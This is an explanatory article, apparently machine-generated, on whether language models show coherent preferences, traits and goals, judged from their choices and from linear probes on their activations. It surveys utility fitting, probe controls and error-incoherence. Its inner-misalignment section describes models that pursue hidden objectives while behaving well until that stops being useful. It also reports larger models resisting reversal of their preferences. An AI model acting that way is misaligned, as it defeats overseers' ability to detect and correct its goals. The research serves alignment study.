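# Internal representations and behavior as evidence of coherence in language models

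## What coherence means and where it can be measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Across many choices and tasks, such a model shows regularities, such as favoring some tasks over others, keeping up a certain manner, or working toward some end. Coherence is the degree to which those choices, traits or goals fit one consistent description. Researchers look for it in the model's behavior and in the numbers the model computes to produce that behavior. These two kinds of evidence can give quite different impressions of how coherent a model is.

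A model's choice between two tasks is a good place to see this. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied such choices in Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google. An earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes the basic experiment. The model receives two tasks, A and B, perhaps a math problem and a short story, with instructions to pick one and complete it. The post's steering experiment used 300 pairs on which the model's choice varied, with task A chosen in 20% to 80% of trials.

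The researchers then used the choices to fit a score for each task, so that the higher-scoring task in a pair tends to be chosen. They repeated the measurement three times with new random seeds, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. They also trained a simple linear model to predict a task's score from Gemma's internal activations as it reads that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with separately measured scores and were right about which task was chosen in 77% of pairs.

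These results show at least that unsteady choices can coexist with a fairly steady ranking, and that information about the ranking is present before the model has anything to compare. They don't show that the model is more orderly inside than outside. The scores came from behavior, with about 15 comparisons per task, and would predict only about 87% of the choices correctly, which is still better than the predictions from the model's internal representations. Some of the apparent wavering may also not be random. The 20% to 80% range pools both orders of presentation, so a pair counts as borderline even if the model always picks whichever task comes first.

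### From tokens to output scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector has 5,376 entries and there are 62 layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally for each token, including those in the residual stream.

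After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores then become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *LLMbench* (2026), a paper on a tool for comparing model outputs, explains that the highest-probability token is always chosen at temperature zero, while above zero the draw is random and two runs can differ.

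Suppose the score for "A" is one point above the score for "B" and no other token is in contention. At a temperature of 1, the model then answers "A" about 73% of the time. The activations leading up to the answer and the margin between the scores are the same in every run, so the answers vary only because of random sampling. In this sense, a model can be steadier inside than its answers suggest, and anyone who can see the output scores can read off the margin. The distinction is less clear when a model writes out its reasoning first, because each sampled token becomes input for the next step, and a small chance difference early on can produce different activations later.

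### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property appears to vary, such as whether a statement is true or how strongly the model favors a task. Researchers usually find one by training a linear probe. They collect activations x for many inputs whose property they already know, then fit a set of weights w and an offset b so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the known values:

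prediction = w · x + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The weight vector w is the direction. For Gemma, the probe has 5,376 weights and one offset, which makes it too simple to work out from scratch how a model will feel about a task. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the model must already have done most of the computation.

A probe can score well without detecting a preference. Gemma favors math problems, for example, so a probe could score well by detecting only math. A probe can also miss information that the model does represent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read a map of a small maze from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe labeled 39.1% of the squares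 correctly, while a probe with one extra layer of computation reached 75.7%. Anyone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the model had hardly any map.

Probing is correlational. To test whether a direction can affect what the model does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations during a run.

h becomes h + c · v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, v is the direction, and c sets the strength and sign of the change. The model then continues computing from the altered vector. In the task-choice experiments, the researchers add the direction on the tokens of one task, subtract it on the tokens of the other, and count how often the model's choice changes. They do the same with a random direction of equal size, because any large enough disturbance might change the choice. The strength has to stay small. In the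 post's experiments, the model's text began to degrade once the change exceeded about 5% of the typical size of the activations. Even a clear result shows only that the direction can change the choice, and the model may still rely on something else when nobody intervenes.

### Preferences, traits and goals

People may mean different things when they call a model coherent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard definition of coherent preferences from decision theory to language models. This definition requires preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates transitivity. When both conditions hold, one can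 give every outcome a number U such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y.

Real choices never fit a single set of numbers perfectly, so Mazeika and colleagues record the probability of each choice and measure how well one set of numbers reproduces those probabilities. Their prompt accepts only "A" or "B", so the model cannot leave a pair unranked. They therefore judge completeness by how decisive the model is and whether it stays decisive when the framing of a comparison changes.

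A model's traits are coherent if its manner and character stay consistent across contexts. For example, a model that flatters its user in a conversation about poetry would also flatter in one about tax law. This is largely independent of whether the model ranks outcomes consistently. A model could be cautious in every conversation and still prefer Rome to Paris, Paris to Tokyo, and Tokyo to Rome as a holiday destination. A language model can also take on a persona, meaning a character or role, and the helpful Assistant that users normally meet is only the default one. Gilg and colleagues point out that the preferences a model shows may belong to the persona and not to the model, and the same may be true of its traits.

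The remaining sense of coherence is sustained pursuit of a goal, which can only be observed over many steps. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B walk through mazes one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. The model is best described as pursuing the goal, but not only the goal.

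Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model may give a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes when asked, but never act to bring about the one it ranks highest.

### Noise and context dependence

A model's choices can vary for two reasons that have little to do with each other. With invented numbers:

- Noise: ten runs of one prompt give the cheese recipe seven times and the algebra problem three times.
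- Context dependence: with "You hate cheese" added in front, ten runs give the algebra problem every time.

Averaging over more runs reduces noise but not context dependence, which is a systematic change in preferences or representations with the role, prompt or conversation. In the Gemma experiments, task scores from new random seeds correlated with the original scores at 0.94. Under prompts that gave the model new tastes, the correlation with the default scores fell to 0.11.

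*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how temperature and deployment context each affect the preferences of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, among 15 countries. The experiment used several contexts, including a vlog. Changing the temperature barely affected the overall rankings. Their average correlation with the original rankings was at least 0.976, and countries moved by an average of about half a place at most. Changing the context had a larger effect. At a temperature of 1, 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts showed a statistically significant difference, and at lower temperatures 25 to 31 did.

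Sampling may produce too little noise to be interesting. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", the model's answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature only spreads out the probabilities a model already has, so it has little effect when nearly all of the probability is on one answer. The study describes variation across runs of one model as noise around a single fixed judgment, unlike variation across a group of people, who actually disagree with each other.

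Whether context dependence counts against coherence depends on how we describe the model's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play a cruel character, its task scores correlated at −0.146 with those of the default Assistant. This result contradicts the description "this model prefers harmless tasks." It may well be consistent with "this model prefers whatever its current character would prefer," but under that description it is unclear whether the model has any preferences apart from the character's.

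### Inner misalignment

The term "inner misalignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Training selects a network by some criterion, which they call the base objective. The resulting network may itself search through possible actions or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside it, which they call the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective directly. It is whatever objective produced good results during training, and it may differ from the base objective. In a broader sense that doesn't require explicit search, inner misalignment means that a trained model pursues an objective different from the one it was trained on.

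Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behavior in all of those mazes, so an observer cannot tell which objective the agent has, however long they watch it there. The two objectives lead to different behavior in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door. There, the agent may competently make its way to the red object instead of the door.

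The choice between internal and behavioral evidence matters because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from the system's actions. Arghal and colleagues add two practical worries about relying on behavior. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a model with a misaligned goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it.

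Examining a model's internal representations doesn't fully avoid this problem. Suppose someone trains a probe for "door" on activations from the red-door mazes. "Door" and "red" label exactly the same squares there, so the probe may detect either one, and its accuracy in those mazes can't show which. Someone still has to think of testing the probe on the blue door.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note that the usual misalignment scenario requires a system that has the wrong objective and remains a coherent optimizer over a long horizon. A model whose errors scatter at random could still do serious damage, but the damage would look more like an industrial accident than the result of a plan. Hubinger and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume internal search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary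 or sufficient.

Researchers can run choice tests on any model that answers questions, but they need access to a model's weights to read its activations. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from open-weight models much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026. An internal finding about Gemma-3-27B may not hold for a system many times more capable.

It is still unclear whether models have more internal structure than their behavior shows. To show that they do, an internal reading would have to predict something that the best summary of a model's behavior misses, and the probe in the task-choice experiment does not do that. It is also unclear whether internal or behavioral evidence is the better guide to a misaligned objective. This is harder to test because, if the misaligned objective has agreed with the intended one in every situation so far, there are no examples that a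 choice test or a probe could use to tell them apart.

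## What choices and errors show about coherence

A model's fitted utilities are the numbers that best reproduce its choices. Mazeika and colleagues computed them for 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from small and personal ones, such as receiving a kayak, to enormous ones, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. The most capable were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026.

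### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Each prompt asks the model to pick one of two outcomes by letter. The researchers usually run each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also present each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick one letter more often. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to test, so an algorithm chooses which pairs to try next. It favors pairs whose current utility estimates are close and outcomes that have been compared only a few times.

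They then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Outcome x wins a comparison with y whenever its draw is higher, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) falls below t. The means give the ranking, and the variances allow for choices that change from run to run.

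Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and every variance is 1. For x against y, the difference of 1 divided by √2 is about 0.71, which gives a probability of 0.76. The probability is the same for y against z. For x against z, the difference is 2, which gives a probability of 0.92.

If we ask about each pair once, with fresh draws each time, the answers can form a cycle in two ways. Either x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, with probability 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.08, or about 4.5%, or all three go the other way, with probability 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.92, or about 5.3%. So about 10% of such triads contain a cycle, even though the means are perfectly ordered. A cycle in single answers can therefore come from noise alone, and asking many times and taking the majority would remove such a cycle.

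The rate of cycles depends on how decisive the choices are as well as on whether an order exists. With means of 4, 2 and 0, the rate in the example drops to about 0.8%. The rate would be 25% if the model's answers were coin flips, and would also average 25% if the model had a firm preference within each pair, assigned at random.

### What the forced choices show

In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found preference cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triads. The rate fell sharply as models improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the study uses as a stand-in for scale. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the low rate of cycles rules out that these choices were firm but arbitrary. Fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately as models got larger.

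This is good evidence of a shared order, but many of the comparisons are easy. Any model that can distinguish good news from bad will put a fall in world poverty, a kayak and an asteroid strike in the same order every time. A low rate of cycles across random triads is therefore weaker evidence of consistency between outcomes the model values about equally.

The utilities have structure beyond a ranking. An agent that maximizes expected utility should value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to doing this, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

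The researchers also built 20 small scenarios in which one situation makes a good or bad ending more likely. The larger the model, the more it valued situations according to their likely endings. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. So the models' utilities seem to depend on what the models have learned about how the world works.

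Some of the values are more troubling. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives and estimated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. The utilities of different models became more alike with scale, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, some of the coherence comes from shared training text.

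All of these results come from one-letter answers. To test less constrained behavior, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and checked how often the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

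The cycle rate of under 1% and the rate of just over 60% for naming the best option measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that a model's preferences are coherent in comparisons but not in practice. Naming the single best option is harder than avoiding a cycle among three, especially if several paintings are nearly tied. In the worked example, a model that followed the Thurstonian formula exactly would name x as the best of the three only about 73% of the time. A model answering an open question may also fail to think of the painting it would have chosen from a list.

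Even so, in up to 40% of cases the largest models named something other than their top-ranked option. The low rate of cycles shows that answers in one format are consistent with each other, but not that the same ranking determines what a model does when nobody lists the options.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers to find the ranking underneath. Hägele and colleagues study the variation that such averaging removes. They run a model many times on a task with a known correct result and split its error into two parts:

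error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes differ from run to run and cancel out on average.

Their coding experiment is the easiest to follow. A model attempts each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, 30 times, and automated tests check the resulting code. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Three hypothetical tests would come out as follows:

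| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The error-incoherence of a single test is its pass rate, so it is highest for tests the model nearly always passes. For a group of tests, it is the average pass rate weighted by how often each test fails. A high value therefore means that most failures occur on tests the model often passes, not that the model fails a lot or behaves chaotically overall.

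The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the number of reasoning tokens or actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in tests of Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family from Alibaba. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions, coding and questions about AI safety.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To check, the researchers split the runs of each science question at the median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

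Model size had a less uniform effect. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy, and Llama 3 models did not show it on MMLU. Bias and variance both fell as models grew, but on hard questions bias fell faster. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

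The result for easy questions needs some caution because the calculation assumes that every answer key is right. If a key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the correct answer appears to make a consistent mistake. As real errors become rare, questions with faulty keys would make up more of the measured error.

In a toy experiment, researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Increasing network size reduced bias much faster than variance. The networks learned where the lowest point was before they could move toward it reliably. They ran at temperature zero, so the variance came from differences between 4,096 starting points, not from random sampling.

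Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. If variance initially made up half of the error, averaging 32 answers would cut its share to about 3%. Larger reasoning budgets also helped slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. But averaging can't undo an agent's action, such as deleting a file, and Hägele and colleagues expect that noise will often be impossible to correct when actions are irreversible.

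### How orderly choices and scattered errors fit together

These findings are compatible with the orderly forced choices. A forced choice takes one token, while a coding task may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. Suppose that 99% of the time a model takes the action it ranks highest, and that its slips are independent and never corrected. Even if its ranking were perfectly stable, it would get through 100 steps without a slip only about 37% of the time.

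There are also no correct answers for fitted utilities to match. They measure whether a model's preferences agree with each other, while error-incoherence measures how a model misses a target that someone else set.

Both kinds of evidence can come from the same question, however. Hägele and colleagues ask Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and its answer switches between A and B in almost every run. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. A Thurstonian fit would record such a pair as close to a tie. That summarizes the answers fairly, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or reasons its way to a different firm conclusion each time.

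Some of the measured variance may be context dependence rather than sampling noise. For the general-knowledge and science questions, the 30 answers came from prompts with ten different sets of example questions, with three runs for each set.

### Changing the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much a model's apparent values depend on the form of the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). The models ran at temperature zero, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

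In another experiment, models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect when the letters differed in long-term versus short-term outlook (effect size 0.770) and almost none when they differed in attitude to hierarchy (0.015). Asking for reasons first is a more substantial change than reordering a list, since it gives the model more text to base its rating on.

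Khan and colleagues challenge Mazeika and colleagues most directly on the value of lives in different countries. They asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to favor one side, GPT-4o ranked the countries unequally, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely a product of the format and shouldn't be taken as deeply ingrained biases.

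That conclusion is slightly too strong. Khan and colleagues compared each pair in both directions, so a habit of favoring whichever country comes first can't easily explain the forced ranking. GPT-4o tends to favor some countries over others when it must choose. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and choosing "No preference" could be a trained way of declining to answer. But a tendency that disappears whenever the model can abstain is weak evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one. The tendency matters most in decisions that don't allow abstention, such as where to send a single ambulance.

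### Does averaging over formats solve the problem?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when GPT-4o has to answer with a letter and picks "A" regardless of the order of the options, it is expressing indifference between them. It does this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it takes $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts the "always A" answers as a 50–50 split, and across many models this averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

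The money example makes this reading plausible, but a simple bias toward the letter A that decides only close calls would produce the same answers. Either way, the two options are nearly tied, so averaging is reasonable.

They also varied the language, punctuation, wording and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities correlated strongly across these versions, which shows that the overall ranking survives many surface changes. But none of the versions included a neutral option, so they don't answer the objection about forced choice. When outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid, correlations can also stay high even if many close comparisons flip.

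Averaging is harder to justify when a change of format reverses a strong preference. If a model picks x 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another, the average is 50% and the fit records a tie, even though the model has a clear preference under each wording. For the order of options, the $10,000 and $1,000 questions help to show that a tie is the right description. A change of role or situation would need its own similar test.

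### Stated principles and actual decisions

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse in general with the choices they make in specific cases. They wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten paraphrases, and recorded how often the model favored a given principle. They then measured how much that frequency changed in concrete scenarios, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). The average change was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

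Some of these shifts look like real inconsistency. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when playing Peter and the higher earner when playing Kate, though the other details matched. When asked for its reasons, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. Other shifts are weaker evidence of inconsistency. The model accepted sacrificing one life to save five and had a car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but refused to have it hit one instead of two. These answers don't strictly minimize deaths, but a rule that allows harm only for a large enough benefit would fit all three.

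Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to be left out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, but it took sides in concrete scenarios. Like GPT-4o with its middle option, it revealed more of a preference when the situation called for a decision.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic, medical decisions and separated a model's beliefs from its values. They gave models patient information and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability that the patient had the disease. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems.

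The researchers inferred how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake from its probabilities and decisions. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease, and 0.5 for deferring. If the model puts the probability of disease at 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the disease and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, which makes it the best choice. The researchers found the penalties that best explained all of a model's decisions, then counted how many of those decisions had the lowest expected penalty.

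The paper describes the resulting consistency as substantial but imperfect. A high score on this test is not always impressive, because a model that diagnosed disease in every patient would look perfectly consistent with a very high penalty for missed disease. However, the fitted penalties also predicted how much the decisions would improve if a prompt changed the model's beliefs or priorities.

All of the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their own decisions and to adopt costs that the researchers specified. The costs inferred from the models' decisions described their actions substantially better than the costs they stated, so a model's choices are much better evidence of its priorities than its own account of them.

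## Probes that predict a model's fitted utilities

A model's activations may be another source of evidence about its priorities, because a linear probe can turn them into a score for a single option. Coherence here means coherence of preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues trained such probes on the 500 outcomes from their choice experiments. They gave each model one outcome at a time and recorded its hidden states, the activations that each layer passes to the next. The probe computes the mean and variance of each outcome's utility as linear functions of the hidden state, whereas the ordinary fit lets them take any value.

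The researchers trained the probes on the same choices as before. The probes predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models and at deeper layers. As model size increased, the accuracy of the probe at the best layer approached that of the freely fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain representations of utility, and that coherent values are therefore not just an external phenomenon.

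The probes predicted the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices did, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report that any probe did better. Their result therefore isn't evidence that the activations contain structure the choices lack.

The test may also have been fairly easy. An outcome that never appeared in a comparison has no freely fitted utility, so testing the probe against fitted utilities requires new pairs of familiar outcomes. A probe could do well on those by memorizing each outcome's utility. A probe on Gemma-3-27B, for example, has 5,376 weights and only 500 outcomes to fit, so some setting of the weights will generally match any utilities for those outcomes. Larger models tend to have longer hidden states, which could account for part of the improvement with scale. Memorization doesn't easily explain the improvement with depth, since a model's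 hidden states have the same length at every layer.

### The circularity problem

Suppose a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each 90% of the time. If the variances are equal, the Thurstonian fit gives all three the same utility, and a probe trained on those utilities learns to give them the same score. The probe's scores therefore don't reveal the cycle, even though the cycle makes the model's preferences incoherent.

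A linear probe gives each option one number, and numbers can't form a cycle, so its scores are complete and transitive whatever the activations contain. The scores are therefore not evidence that the model has complete and transitive preferences internally. Their order comes from the procedure that fitted the utilities, which the probe is trained to predict.

If a probe predicts the utilities of new tasks, the activations must contain information related to the model's preferences. But we can't infer from this whether the internal representation is more coherent than the choices, less coherent, or about the same.

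A probe could predict choices better than the fitted utilities do without detecting anything that more comparisons wouldn't reveal. The Gemma experiments used about 15 comparisons per task, so each fitted utility contains some sampling error. A probe trained on thousands of tasks averages out much of that error.

Better evidence would come from predicting behavior that wasn't used in the fit. For example, a probe trained on math and coding tasks might correctly rank fiction tasks. Its scores might also change appropriately when a prompt changes the model's preferences, without retraining the probe. Or it might predict what the model does in a setting quite unlike the original choices. A table of fitted utilities can't make these predictions because it only contains scores for the tasks and conditions already measured.

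### Controls for any probe

Researchers also need to rule out less interesting explanations for a probe's accuracy, the most basic being overlap between training and test data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) examines whether hidden states reveal which of two replies a person preferred. Its first version tested probes on rows derived from their own training pairs. With a later split that kept all data from each pair together, a linear probe picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs.

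Testing a utility probe on new tasks may not be enough if they share a topic with the training tasks. Algebra problems are similar, for example, so a probe that detects algebra will do well on both old and new ones. Researchers therefore leave an entire topic out of training and test the probe on that topic.

A text-only baseline addresses a related worry, that the wording of a task gives away the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that sees just the prompt and a constant guess of the most common answer. Text-only classifiers can do much better than chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted questions by the kind of thinking they call for with 90% accuracy, but a classifier based on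 word frequencies reached 73%, where chance was 16.7%.

How much a probe adds over text alone depends on what it predicts. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that probes for malicious prompts do about as well as classifiers based on short word sequences. The paper's own probes were used instead to find a safety classifier's mistakes. They caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, depending on the model and dataset, while a text-only version caught 7% to 56%.

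*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a query required when its wording was misleading. On 220 such queries, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted feature right in 79% of cases, compared with about 62% for the stronger text baselines.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is learning the labels by itself instead of reading them from the activations. Researchers assign labels at random and train the same kind of probe on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, gives the resulting measure:

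selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the activations. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), the original concern was that a probe might memorize each word's label. In grammar tasks, for example, "dog" can appear in both the training and test data, so a probe could simply learn that "dog" is a noun.

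A control task would suit the probes of Mazeika and colleagues well. It would assign random utilities to the 500 outcomes, simulate choices from them, and measure how well a probe predicts held-out pairs. The same control is too easy to beat when a probe is tested on new tasks, because the random scores of some tasks carry no information about the random scores of others.

A more demanding version shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control for probes that predict success from points along a chain of reasoning. The shuffling kept the success rate at each position and randomized everything else, so a control probe could learn only those rates. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed the control. For utilities, the equivalent would be to shuffle scores within each topic. The control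 probe could then learn that math problems have high utilities on average, but not which math problems have the highest.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information, which takes steering or a similar intervention.

### New tasks and new topics

Gilg and colleagues (May 2026, later revised) ran several of these tests to find out whether models have evaluative representations, meaning internal features that encode how good an option is and influence whether the model chooses it. A probe might instead rely on descriptive features, such as whether a task involves math.

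They collected 6,000 tasks from real ChatGPT conversations, instruction datasets, math competitions, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. They fitted utilities to the choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba. The probes trained on 5,000 tasks, using activations from the end of each task prompt. The other 1,000 tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices, served as the test. To test new topics, the researchers trained on 13 of 14 topics and predicted utilities for the remaining one. The correlations with the fitted utilities were:

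| Model | New tasks | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The small drop on held-out topics is good evidence that the probes don't just recognize particular topics. But the held-out topics partly overlap with the training topics. The earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had separate categories for harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate models. A probe trained without harmful requests could still learn from the other two categories that dangerous-looking tasks score low.

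The text-only baseline in that post was originally a small text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector. Its correlation on held-out topics was only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A commenter objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters wasn't a fair comparison and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The post's author agreed, and the new baseline almost matched the 0.63 correlation of a probe on the pre-trained version of Gemma, from before its training as an assistant.

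Much of the original advantage over text therefore came from a weak baseline. The paper uses the stronger encoder, and the probes on both models still beat it. The margin is wider on held-out topics. The chat model's activations seem to contain something that a good general description of the task lacks.

The probe may be reading something other than a valuation. Training as an assistant might simply teach a model to gather information about a task at the end of the user's message, where the probe reads it. This possibility comes up in the post's discussion. The result for pre-trained Gemma is also puzzling, since a model with no assistant training wouldn't obviously have preferences of its own. The post suggests that it may have learned what various characters value, or only descriptive features that correlate with value.

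The commenter proposed a sharper test with two models, A and B. Researchers would train probes on A's activations to predict B's preferences, and on B's activations to predict A's. If activations contain a model's own preferences, each model's activations should predict its choices better than the other model's activations do. The author planned to try something similar, but noted that the models would need sufficiently different preferences. If both favor the same tasks, good prediction across models shows very little.

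### Preferences that change with the prompt

If a probe tracks only a task's content, its score for that task should stay the same when the model's preferences change. To test this, Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured the change in each task's probe score and in how often the model chose it. The prompts covered eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather.

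On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.65 in the earlier post. The higher figure slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because half of the prompts push preferences up and half push them down, so a probe that got only the direction right would still show a high correlation. However, the probe had never been trained on such prompts. When the researchers fitted new utilities under each prompt, the probe's scores correlated with them at 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the default utilities.

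Another commenter suggested that the probe might detect what is likely to appear in the model's answer, not what the model values. The author replied that the probe scores one task on its own, outside any choice. The probe therefore isn't detecting the winner of a comparison. Prominence is not a good explanation either, since "you hate cheese" draws as much attention to cheese as "you adore cheese" does.

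The reply leaves one version of the objection unanswered. Each task prompt asks the model to do the task, so the activations at the end of the prompt may indicate whether the model is about to comply or refuse. Harmful requests are among the tasks Gemma ranks lowest, and a probe that detected upcoming refusals would correctly rank those requests low.

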